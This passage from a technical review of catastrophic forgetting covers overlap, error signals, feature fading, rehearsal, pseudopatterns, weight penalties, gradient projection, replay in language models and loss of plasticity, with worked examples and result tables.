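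One likely reason is that the raw cosine overstates the overlap between unrelated items. Hidden states in transformers tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about, so 0.45 may be close to the value for unrelated text. The derivation also assumes that the new facts all have different answers, none of which is the right answer to the old fact. Both assumptions fail when a million places are assigned to real countries.

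### Less forgetting with the same overlap

Self-distillation reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2 without making the new facts less similar to the old ones. The model first trains on familiar facts for one epoch to learn the question format. The training program then freezes a copy of the model and continues with the full set of facts, training the model both to give the right answers and to keep its next-token probabilities close to those of the frozen copy.

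Kaplan and colleagues compared this with methods that restrict changes to the weights. The table shows each method at its best setting. Elastic weight consolidation was at a disadvantage because it normally needs the original training data, and the researchers had to use a sample of familiar facts instead.

| Method | Old facts correct | New facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
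| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The memory model may explain why self-distillation works better. A penalty on weight changes is the same for two equally large changes, even if one disturbs many old answers and the other disturbs none. Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in the answers. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, matching the frozen copy on just its 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough to cut the loss on old facts from about 10 points to 3. Matching it on 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

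Self-distillation also reduced the drift in old hidden states. During ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places, the hidden states of old places in a middle layer drifted about 11% from their starting directions, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. With self-distillation, the drift levelled off at about 5%, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on identifiers.

The direction of the drift is harder to reconcile with French's account. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the representations of old and invented places moved apart, with the average cosine between them falling by about 0.09. Under self-distillation, it barely changed. So the model that separated old from new more also forgot more, whereas French concluded in 1994 that greater separation meant less forgetting.

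Kaplan and colleagues suggest that new representations form their own clusters and push nearby old ones aside. If so, similarity before training predicts the damage, and separation during training helps cause it. Separation may protect an old item only if its representation stays where later layers can still use it.

Self-distillation also worked on more ordinary training data. The model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. With self-distillation, its accuracy on old facts ended 1.7 points below the highest value in any run, compared with 7.4 points below for ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 229 questions, so each one counts for about 0.4 points.

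### Error signals set the direction

In transformers, as in French's one-layer network, overlap alone doesn't determine whether training on one item helps or harms another. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive a formula for how training on one token, u, changes the model's confidence in another, o. In simplified notation, the log-probability of o changes by

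Δ ≈ η (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + η (Rᵀg_o · Rᵀg_u) H

Here h is a token's final hidden state, and R is the matrix of output weights. H is the similarity of the two tokens' hidden states, summed over the other layers, plus a small term for tokens their contexts share. The error signal g has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The correct token's entry is 1 minus the probability the model gives it, and every other token's entry is the negative of the probability the model gives that token.

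The first term comes from changes to the output weights and the second from changes to the layers below. Each is a similarity between hidden states multiplied by an alignment between error signals. In the second term, the output weights can link different tokens, so training on one token can affect another even when their error signals have little in common.

To illustrate the first term, suppose the model can give only three answers, Italy, Greece and Spain, and assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for both Milan and Bergadena. The right answer for Milan is Italy, so its error signal is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1).

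- If training teaches that Bergadena is in Greece, its error signal is (−0.8, 0.9, −0.1). The dot product with Milan's is −0.24, so the model becomes less confident about Milan.
- If training teaches that Bergadena is in Italy, its error signal is the same as Milan's. The dot product is 0.06, so the model becomes more confident about Milan.

The similarity of the hidden states multiplies these numbers. A similarity of 0.7 gives −0.17 or 0.04, and a similarity of 0.2 gives −0.05 or 0.01. Positive overlap changes the size of the effect, but not whether it is harmful or helpful.

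Overlap is nearly always positive in real transformers. Ren and colleagues compared about 5,000 pairs of tokens, one from a mathematics word problem and one from a multiple-choice exam question. Most of the cosines were above zero in every model family they tested. The zero overlap that French thought would guarantee protection from forgetting therefore hardly occurs in these models. If overlap alone caused forgetting, training on almost anything would damage almost everything else.

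The formula uses error signals to predict the direction of each effect, which works less well at the very start of fine-tuning. At that point, it predicts direction little better than chance, though it ranks the effects by size quite well, with a correlation of about 0.88 in one test. After about 100 updates, when the model has begun to adapt to the new data, the formula gets the direction right for about 70% of token pairs, and for about 90% of those with large effects.

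### Collision and erosion

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways training damages old behaviour. In a collision, a few updates with very large errors cause most of the damage. In erosion, many small updates all push in the same direction.

They detect likely collisions from the size of the error signal, which they call its energy:

E = 1 − 2p + Σ_i p_i²

where p is the model's probability for the correct token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Energy lies between 0 and 2. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 and spreads the rest over thousands of others, energy is about 0.98. If it gives 0.95 to a single wrong token, energy is about 1.88. The correct token is equally improbable in both cases, but in the second the update has to overturn a confident prediction, and an old item may depend on that same prediction.

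High-energy updates are common when a model trains on answers written by someone else and rare when it trains on its own answers. The researchers use this difference to explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to cause less forgetting. French's mavericks are an early example of the same kind of conflict.

To test this, they fine-tuned three models on 50,000 mathematics problems and skipped every update with energy above a threshold of 1.8 or 1.5. The models' scores on a separate mathematics test were at most 2.6 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their scores on an instruction-following test by 13 to 15 points, and skipping high-energy updates reduced that loss by less than 3 points. The benefit of a related method grew with the learning rate, as the collision account predicts, but collisions do not seem to have caused most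 of the loss in this experiment.

Erosion was much more visible. After the mathematics training, the researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and told them to return only a letter from A to D. One model, Qwen3-4B, broke this instruction 11% of the time before fine-tuning and 64% afterwards, often by writing out a solution as in the training data. When the researchers extracted the letter from these longer replies, accuracy had fallen only from 69.4% to 68.1%, so the model had kept most of its knowledge.

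Skipping high-energy updates did little to prevent this, because no single update had to be large. Changing the format of the training data worked better. The researchers replaced the usual "Question" and "Answer" labels with "Problem" and "Result" during fine-tuning, then tested the models with the usual labels. The table shows how often the models failed to return only a letter.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training with the usual labels | After training with the changed labels |
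|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 63.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% | 88.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

When trained with the new labels, "Problem" and "Result", two of the three models kept much more of their old behaviour. The smallest gained almost nothing from the change, which the researchers do not explain. None of the models did worse in mathematics, but they failed at least 95% of the time when the multiple-choice questions used the new labels.

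This partly supports French's explanation. Changing the labels makes the hidden states during training less similar to those in later use, and the model forgets less of the behaviour tied to the old labels. But the new labels also change the error signals, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Neither collision nor erosion requires unusually high overlap. With the moderate overlap normal in a transformer, a few large errors, or many small ones that push the weights in the same direction, can be enough to cause forgetting.

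### Superposition, fading and misaligned readout

A network can also forget without any increase in overlap. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* explains how by describing hidden layers in terms of features, meaning patterns or concepts such as "yellow". Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the activity of the whole layer is a weighted sum of these directions:

a(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) φ_i

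where f_i(x) is how strongly feature i is present in input x, and φ_i is the feature's vector. A layer can represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. Their directions can't all be orthogonal, so some of them must overlap.

How cleanly the network can recover a feature depends on its allocated capacity,

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

which is 1 if the feature is orthogonal to all the others. If two features of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, each has a capacity of 0.74.

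New training can damage a feature in three ways:

- Its direction can turn towards another feature's, which increases overlap and lowers the capacity of both.
- Its vector can become shorter, which the paper calls fading. If the first feature in the example shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the other's rises to 0.92, although the angle between them has not changed.
- The feature can change while the later weights that extract it, its readout, stay the same. If two orthogonal features both turn by 90 degrees, each keeps a capacity of 1, but the old readout for the first now picks up the second.

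Existing overlap between features can turn fading from a recoverable loss into a lasting one. If a fading feature is orthogonal to all the others, its capacity stays at 1 until it vanishes, and a stronger readout can restore its signal. If it overlaps with others, a stronger readout also amplifies their interference.

A simple model with one layer of features and one output shows when training changes a feature. Rearranged, the paper's result for the average change during a new task is

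Δφ_i = η × average[(y − ŷ) f_i] × w

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the network's output, and w is the new task's readout. The change is again a product of error and activity, which accounts for the paper's best case (the new task leaves the feature inactive) and its worst (the two tasks use it in conflicting ways).

Adding weight decay or depth to the model weakens the guarantee in the best case. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, so features that the new task never uses gradually fade. When the researchers added layers below the features, the network forgot even if the tasks used entirely separate features. The features lost little capacity, but their strength changed, so the old readouts no longer fitted them. Features that are separate in one layer may still depend on shared weights in lower layers.

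In simulations of the worst case, where every task activated every feature, adding readouts increased both overlap and fading. Training moves features along the directions that the current readouts use, so a feature is safe if it is orthogonal to all of them. In a layer with m dimensions, p independent readouts leave only m − p dimensions for such features.

Low overlap between tasks can protect old answers and still make a later task harder to learn. Ren and colleagues find that if two tasks have error signals with little in common, training on one can weaken the output weights that carry the other's error signals to the layers below. They trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text, and its later versions learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly than earlier ones. Restoring the original output weights partly reversed the slowdown.

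### Forgetting in an image model

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* examines the features of its image transformer to see which kind of damage occurs in practice. The transformer learned five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, with a separate output layer for each. The researchers tracked the five most important features of each task using a crosscoder, a second network that learns a common set of features for several versions of a model.

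Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned later ones, but the overlap between that task's important features and other features stayed largely stable. The important features' vectors generally grew longer while the model learned the task and shorter afterwards, which suggests that the model forgot because these features faded.

The researchers then checked whether misaligned readouts could explain the loss. They built a new output layer from the features' current directions, weighting each feature by its original importance. If the features had only moved, this should have restored the old accuracy. The new layer did restore it for the first task, which shared features with the second, but hardly helped on the others. Fading was therefore the more likely cause of most of the forgetting.

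This seems to conflict with *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, where a new linear classifier recovered most of the lost accuracy. But that classifier could also use activations from earlier layers, while the rebuilt output layer used only those from the end of the network. Information could also have survived in the image transformer's earlier layers, where old features became more distinct.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the features are only the crosscoder's approximation of what the network uses. The separate output layers also matter, since overlap was higher in a version where all the classes shared one output layer. According to the paper's theory, a shared output layer should do more harm because training on new classes also teaches the model that none of the new images belong to the old classes, which suppresses old features that the new images happen to activate.

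### Four meanings of overlap

These studies use the word "overlap" for different quantities, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

| Work | What overlaps | When measured | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (1991) | Hidden patterns of two items | After training on the original items | Average of the smaller activations |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Hidden states of old and new names | Before fine-tuning | Cosine |
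| Ren and colleagues | Hidden states of two tokens in context | During fine-tuning | Dot products, added over layers |
| *Putting a Face to Forgetting* | Directions of two features | After each task | Capacity, with all vectors scaled to length 1 |

In a transformer, the overlap between the same two items can vary, because a token's hidden state depends on the text before it. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated pairs of tokens in the prompts of six language models until the models could predict the second token from the first. When the two tokens were moderately similar, their hidden states became less similar as the models learned the pair, although no weights changed. An overlap score can therefore depend on the prompt used to measure it, though the experiment did not directly test forgetting after fine-tuning.

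The largest difference is between overlapping items and overlapping features. Suppose a network represents a lemon as "yellow" plus "fruit" and a canary as "yellow" plus "bird", with three orthogonal features of equal length. The two items have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so French's account would predict some interference between them, even though the features do not overlap.

The image model is therefore weaker evidence against French's explanation than it first appears. The overlap that stayed stable was between features. The features important to the old tasks also stayed active during the new tasks, where they were needed for different answers, so images from different tasks probably still shared much of their hidden activity. Forgetting occurred without an increase in overlap, but it may still have depended on the existing sharing.

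## Can a network keep overlapping representations and still remember?

A network can remember old items whose representations overlap heavily with new ones if something else stops the new training from overwriting them. McCloskey and Cohen's network, for example, could learn both sets of sums when training mixed them. Whether overlap leads to forgetting therefore depends on the order of training.

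### Why mixed training works

The two-input linear learner can remember both answers even though its inputs overlap. In the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.6 and answers of 1 and −1, learning the second answer nearly erased the first. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −2) give both answers correctly, and a learner that keeps alternating between the inputs will approach those weights. Each correction still damages the other answer, but by less each time. A full round leaves 36% of the previous error, the square of the cosine, so five rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size.

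The inputs overlap as much at the end of training as at the start. More overlap slows mixed training, but the training fails only if identical inputs require different answers.

Mixed training changes both how the weights move and where they end up. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in language models learning new facts, where replaying old data shifts the point where training converges. Even a small share of old data helps.

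Networks with hidden layers provide weaker evidence that a network can remember despite overlap. Murre found that backpropagation gave items distinct hidden patterns when it trained on them together, so mixed training may succeed partly by reducing overlap. Reduced overlap cannot explain the linear learner's success, because its patterns are fixed.

### Rehearsal and pseudopatterns

Rehearsal trains the network on old and new data together instead of one after the other. According to van de Ven and colleagues, fairly small amounts of old data can be enough, because learning something usually takes more training than keeping it. They also describe a proposal to replay only old items that resemble the new ones, since new learning should interfere little with unrelated items. This proposal uses French's premise that overlap causes interference to decide what to rehearse.

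Rehearsal requires the old items, which are often no longer available. French gave the example of his grandfather's kitchen table, which he remembered vividly after twenty years without seeing it. In his 1997 experiments, slower learning did not make up for the lack of rehearsal. A network with four hidden units learned twelve patterns and then two new pairs that French designed to be disruptive. He tried learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0001, but over 50 runs the network never recognized more than 1% of the old patterns exactly. This agrees with the earlier calculation for fixed hidden patterns, in which the learning rate cancels out of the total damage.

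In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed getting substitutes for the old items from the network itself:

1. Before the new training starts, feed the network a random input, such as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Record its output. The input and output together form a pseudopattern.
3. Repeat this to build up a set of pseudopatterns.
4. Train the network on the new items and the pseudopatterns together until it has learned the new items.

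A pseudopattern records what the network's current weights compute for one input, and training on it makes that output less likely to change. It doesn't have to resemble anything the network has learned.

However, random inputs can constrain the weights too much. In the linear example, any two pseudopatterns with inputs in different directions determine both weights. Only the old weights, (1, 0), fit them exactly, so the learner cannot fit the new item without introducing errors on the pseudopatterns. Rehearsing the real old item would leave the second weight free to change. French noted a related problem, that his own networks could fail to finish learning with too many pseudopatterns.

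### Two networks and two memory systems

French's 1997 model learns in one network, the early-processing network, and stores what it has learned in another, the final store. The early-processing network learns each new item together with pseudopatterns from the final store. The early-processing network's weights then replace those in the final store before the next item arrives.

French tested the model on the voting records of 20 members of Congress, presented one at a time and never repeated. Unlike the 1991 and 1994 experiments, this test measured retention. At the end, a standard network correctly recalled the party of about 40% of the members. Adding five pseudopatterns to each new item raised this to 65%, and adding 50 raised it to 85%.

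Pseudopatterns also helped in a harder test, where similar inputs needed opposite answers. The networks first learned whether each of 20 mushrooms was edible, then learned 20 more, each of which differed from one of the originals on at most three of 22 attributes but needed the opposite answer. In this version, the two networks exchanged only pseudopatterns and did not copy weights. The model still classified 78% of the original mushrooms correctly, compared with 49% for standard backpropagation, and relearned the originals in 43 epochs instead of 88.

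Ans and Rousset independently developed a two-network model with better pseudopatterns. As Ans, Rousset and colleagues describe in *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* (2004), each network learns to reproduce its input as well as give the answer. To make a pseudopattern, the network receives a random input, and its reproduction of that input is fed back in as the next input, several times over. This moves the input towards patterns that reflect what the network has learned, which reduces the problem with purely random inputs.

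Both models resemble a theory of human memory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). Damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. McClelland et al. suggest that the hippocampus stores a memory first and then helps to reinstate it in the neocortex, where connections change a little each time. The hippocampus uses sparse, well-separated patterns to learn quickly, while the neocortex uses overlapping ones to capture what experiences have in common. French's remedy of reducing overlap would therefore apply to the hippocampus but not to the neocortex.

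French thought this account was basically right but incomplete. Even if the hippocampus trains the neocortex slowly, new memories can still erase old ones unless the brain mixes the two during learning. McClelland and colleagues had also distinguished this interleaved learning from focused learning on new material alone. French asked where the old material would come from and proposed pseudopatterns as the source.

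French's model doesn't settle whether gradual forgetting always requires some separation, a question he left open in 1999. When he trained the model on measurements of cats and dogs, the hidden pattern for cats became more compact as he added pseudopatterns, although nothing in the procedure required this. But compact patterns can still overlap where it matters, as happened with the voting records in 1994. French reported how concentrated the pattern for cats became, but not how much it overlapped with the pattern for dogs.

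### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses one network and no old examples during new training. It divides the weights into those that old tasks need and those that are free to change. Training on a new task then minimizes the new error plus a penalty:

½ Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

where w_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, and F_i estimates how much a small change in that weight would affect old performance. The estimate comes from a statistical quantity called Fisher information.

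In the linear example, the first input uses only the first weight, so the penalty leaves the second weight free and the learner can reach (1, −2) and keep both answers. If both inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, the first becomes (0.71, 0.71). Their cosine is still 0.6, but both weights now matter equally to the old answer. The usual version of the method treats weights as independent, so it penalizes raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, even though this would leave the old answer unchanged. Because it resists change equally in every direction, a stronger penalty preserves more of the old answer only if the learner learns less of the new one.

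The method therefore works best when old and new items depend on different weights, which is close to the condition French wanted for hidden units. Distributed representations make this separation less likely. According to van de Ven and colleagues, such penalties have had some success when the network is told which task it faces or when every task uses the same set of answers, but they often fail when the network must distinguish classes it learned in different tasks.

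The same review suggests that penalizing changes in the network's answers may be more effective than penalizing changes in its weights. Robins's pseudopatterns and the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used both penalize changes in the answers.

### Projecting updates

Like Kortge's novelty rule, gradient projection separates the weight updates rather than the activations. Doan and colleagues describe two versions. One, orthogonal gradient descent, stores the gradients of the network's outputs for some old examples and removes from each new weight change any part that lies along those gradients.

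In the linear learner, the gradient of an output with respect to the weights is the input. The part of (0.6, 0.8) that is orthogonal to (1, 0) is (0, 0.8). Changing the weights only in that direction leaves the first answer unchanged and eventually leads to (1, −2), the same solution as mixed training. Projection works equally well if the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, because it uses directions instead of individual weights.

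Projection slows learning, because a projected step improves the new answer by only 1 − c² times as much as an ordinary step. The table compares this slowdown with the drawback of mixed training.

| Cosine between the inputs | Rounds of mixed training to cut the error to 1% | Progress per projected step, compared with an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 19% |
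| 0.99 | 230 | 2% |

In this learner, overlap determines how much it costs to keep both answers. It makes doing so impossible only at a cosine of 1.

The second version, gradient episodic memory, stores old examples and calculates the gradient of the error on them. It changes a new step only if the step would increase that error, so steps that help the old tasks go ahead unchanged. Doan and colleagues analyse a variant that always projects the step. They notice that when the network has learned an old example well, the error on it is small, so its gradient contributes little to the protected directions and the method may neglect the examples most worth protecting.

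Projection is also limited by storage and capacity. Each independent direction the method protects leaves one fewer for new learning. In a nonlinear network, the gradients also change as the weights change, so the stored directions gradually become outdated. Doan and colleagues save space by keeping only the main directions of the stored gradients.

Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, limit how far old representations later drift in a few directions chosen for each input. They choose these directions using a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations using a few features at a time), which they train at the end of each task. In pretrained networks, the method combined with rehearsal beat the best conventional alternative by 12.15, 4.79 and 3.22 percentage points on three image datasets.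 Results for networks trained from scratch were mixed.

### Self-generated replay in language models

Language models can produce much better pseudopatterns than Robins's networks, because they can generate text similar to their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) freeze a copy of the model before new training, generate text from it, and penalize the model for changing its next-token predictions on that text. They first tested this method, self-generated replay, on a model with 2 million parameters that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed the model's accuracy on earlier tasks, while self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting.

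They then fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. The model forgot least with the prediction penalty, whether they used real pretraining text or text the model had generated. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas LoRA reduced forgetting in the tests by Kaplan and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues.

In their largest test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes on these passages almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

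The prediction penalty worked just as well with text from another model's training data. But when the researchers simply trained the model to predict this substitute text, it forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn another new kind of text. The protection therefore seems to come from preserving the model's old predictions, and adding general text to the training data does not guarantee it.

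Marek and colleagues argue that a model with spare capacity can learn new material without forgetting what it already knows. They compared two 6-million-parameter models, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. The first could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second was almost full, and its English got worse whenever its Spanish improved. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same pretraining loss, although replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

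Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but the benefit levelled off while the number of training steps needed kept growing. Replay let the models learn quickly at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters and only one new task, so they provide little evidence about long sequences of tasks.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested replay in models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. With a fixed training budget, every replayed example replaces a new one, so more replay reduces forgetting but also reduces new learning. They scored old and new examples and filled each training batch with the highest-scoring ones. A new example's score is the model's loss on it minus the loss of a specialist model trained only on the new material. An old example's score is the increase in the model's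 loss on it since training began.

At the start, the network has forgotten nothing, so the old examples all score zero and the batch contains only new ones. As the network starts to forget, the affected old examples score higher and enter the batch. The table compares this method with fixed replay at equal or nearly equal levels of new learning. Forgetting here means the increase in loss on general text.

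| Model and new material | Fixed replay share | Forgetting with fixed replay | Forgetting with replay on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 10% | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, legal | 10% | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 17% | 0.035 | 0.028 |

Replay on demand reduced the Nemotron model's loss on benchmark tasks after legal training from 6.7 points to 4.9. The advantage on these tasks was smaller for Qwen, whose original training data were unavailable, so the researchers replayed Nemotron's data instead. The comparison matches the number of training tokens but not total computation, since replay on demand also requires training the specialist and scoring the candidates.

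Rehearsal can also appear to work better than it does. In a test from *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model memorized a fixed set of old text snippets repeated over 24 epochs, and its test perplexity rose from 24.6 to 172. Drawing fresh snippets each epoch removed forgetting on text of the same kind but did not help in a different domain. A retention test that uses the same kind of text as the rehearsal can therefore miss forgetting in other domains.

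### When a network stops learning

Even a network that remembers everything may gradually lose its ability to learn anything new during long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of photograph. They measured accuracy on each task just after training on it, so forgetting did not affect the score. The network reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a network with a single layer of weights, and at some learning rates it did worse.

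In a second experiment, a network learned 100 classes of small photographs, five at a time, and kept training on the old classes throughout. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind a network retrained from scratch. By the end its accuracy was 5% lower, despite this rehearsal of the old classes.

Many of the units had become almost always inactive, and the rest had become more alike. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful units. It measures usefulness by a running average of a unit's activation multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes those outgoing weights. In a layer of 512 units, replacing one unit about every 200 updates was enough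 to prevent the loss on the 100 classes.

Some methods that help with one side of the trade-off harm the other. Dropout gave the best retention in Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison, but it made loss of plasticity worse here. Penalizing large weights often preserved plasticity, but *Putting a Face to Forgetting* found that weight decay, a similar method, makes unused features fade.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings). The models cycled through eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually became slower learners, though the changes were small and came later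 in larger models. The researchers estimated when the decline begins as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of language blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to an earlier result by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion.

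Three smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so changing tasks is not the only cause. Dormant units don't fully explain the loss either. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer were dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity with no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle.

### Does reducing overlap use up the network?

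Reducing overlap can make this problem worse if it leaves units permanently silent or frozen, but sparse representations don't have to do this. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call a unit dormant if its average activity is at most 1% of the average for its layer. Suppose each item activates two units in a layer of 100. If the pairs vary so that every unit is active equally often, no unit is dormant. If every item uses the same pair, the other 98 units are dormant. French's voting-record networks with two-unit sharpening were closer to the second case, with most units inactive for both parties.

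Silent units are spare capacity only if training can activate them again. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, an idle unit could learn the second task without disrupting the first. But if a sigmoid unit's output is close to 0 for every input, training hardly changes its weights, and sharpening pushes units towards that state. Continual backpropagation restarts such units.

Freezing has a more direct drawback. *Group and Exclusive Sparse Regularization-based Continual Learning of CNNs* (2026) points out that freezing the units or weights that matter to old tasks may leave a fixed-size network without capacity for new ones. If each task froze a tenth of the weights still free, only about 12% would be free after 20 tasks.

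Sparse connections may have the opposite effect on plasticity from silent units. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates pruning as a way to reduce plasticity loss. Pruning removes connections rather than silencing units, so a benefit from it would not show that French's sharpening is harmless.

Preserving plasticity may also reduce overlap. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, networks that lost plasticity also used fewer independent directions in their hidden layer. If patterns of equal length occupy only r directions, their average squared cosine, counting each pattern with itself, is at least 1/r. This minimum rises from 0.02 with 50 directions to 0.2 with five. Continual backpropagation kept the number of directions high and almost all the units in use. This is closer to the distributed, nearly orthogonal patterns French sought in 1994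 than to the sparse ones he sought in 1991. But Dohare and colleagues did not measure activation overlap, and they kept the old classes in training, so their results don't show whether the extra directions would have reduced forgetting.

### A fixed trade-off or a moving frontier?

Most of this evidence suggests that better methods can improve the trade-off between stability and plasticity. On legal text, replay on demand cut the Nemotron model's forgetting by 43% for the same amount of new learning, which would be impossible if every gain in retention required an equal loss of plasticity. But in some settings the method only matched the best fixed replay share, although it found that balance without a search.

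The trade-off becomes much harder to avoid when a model has nearly used up its capacity. With a weak penalty, Marek and colleagues' heavily trained 6-million-parameter models reached the target level in Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. A strong penalty preserved their English but kept them from reaching the target. The models could still learn, but only by overwriting something they had already learned, and replay cannot add capacity.

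It is less clear whether one method can preserve both memory and plasticity over very long training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite an algorithm by Cho and colleagues that aims to preserve both in language models with more than a billion parameters. Its plasticity tests covered only eight tasks, which may be too few for a loss of plasticity to appear.
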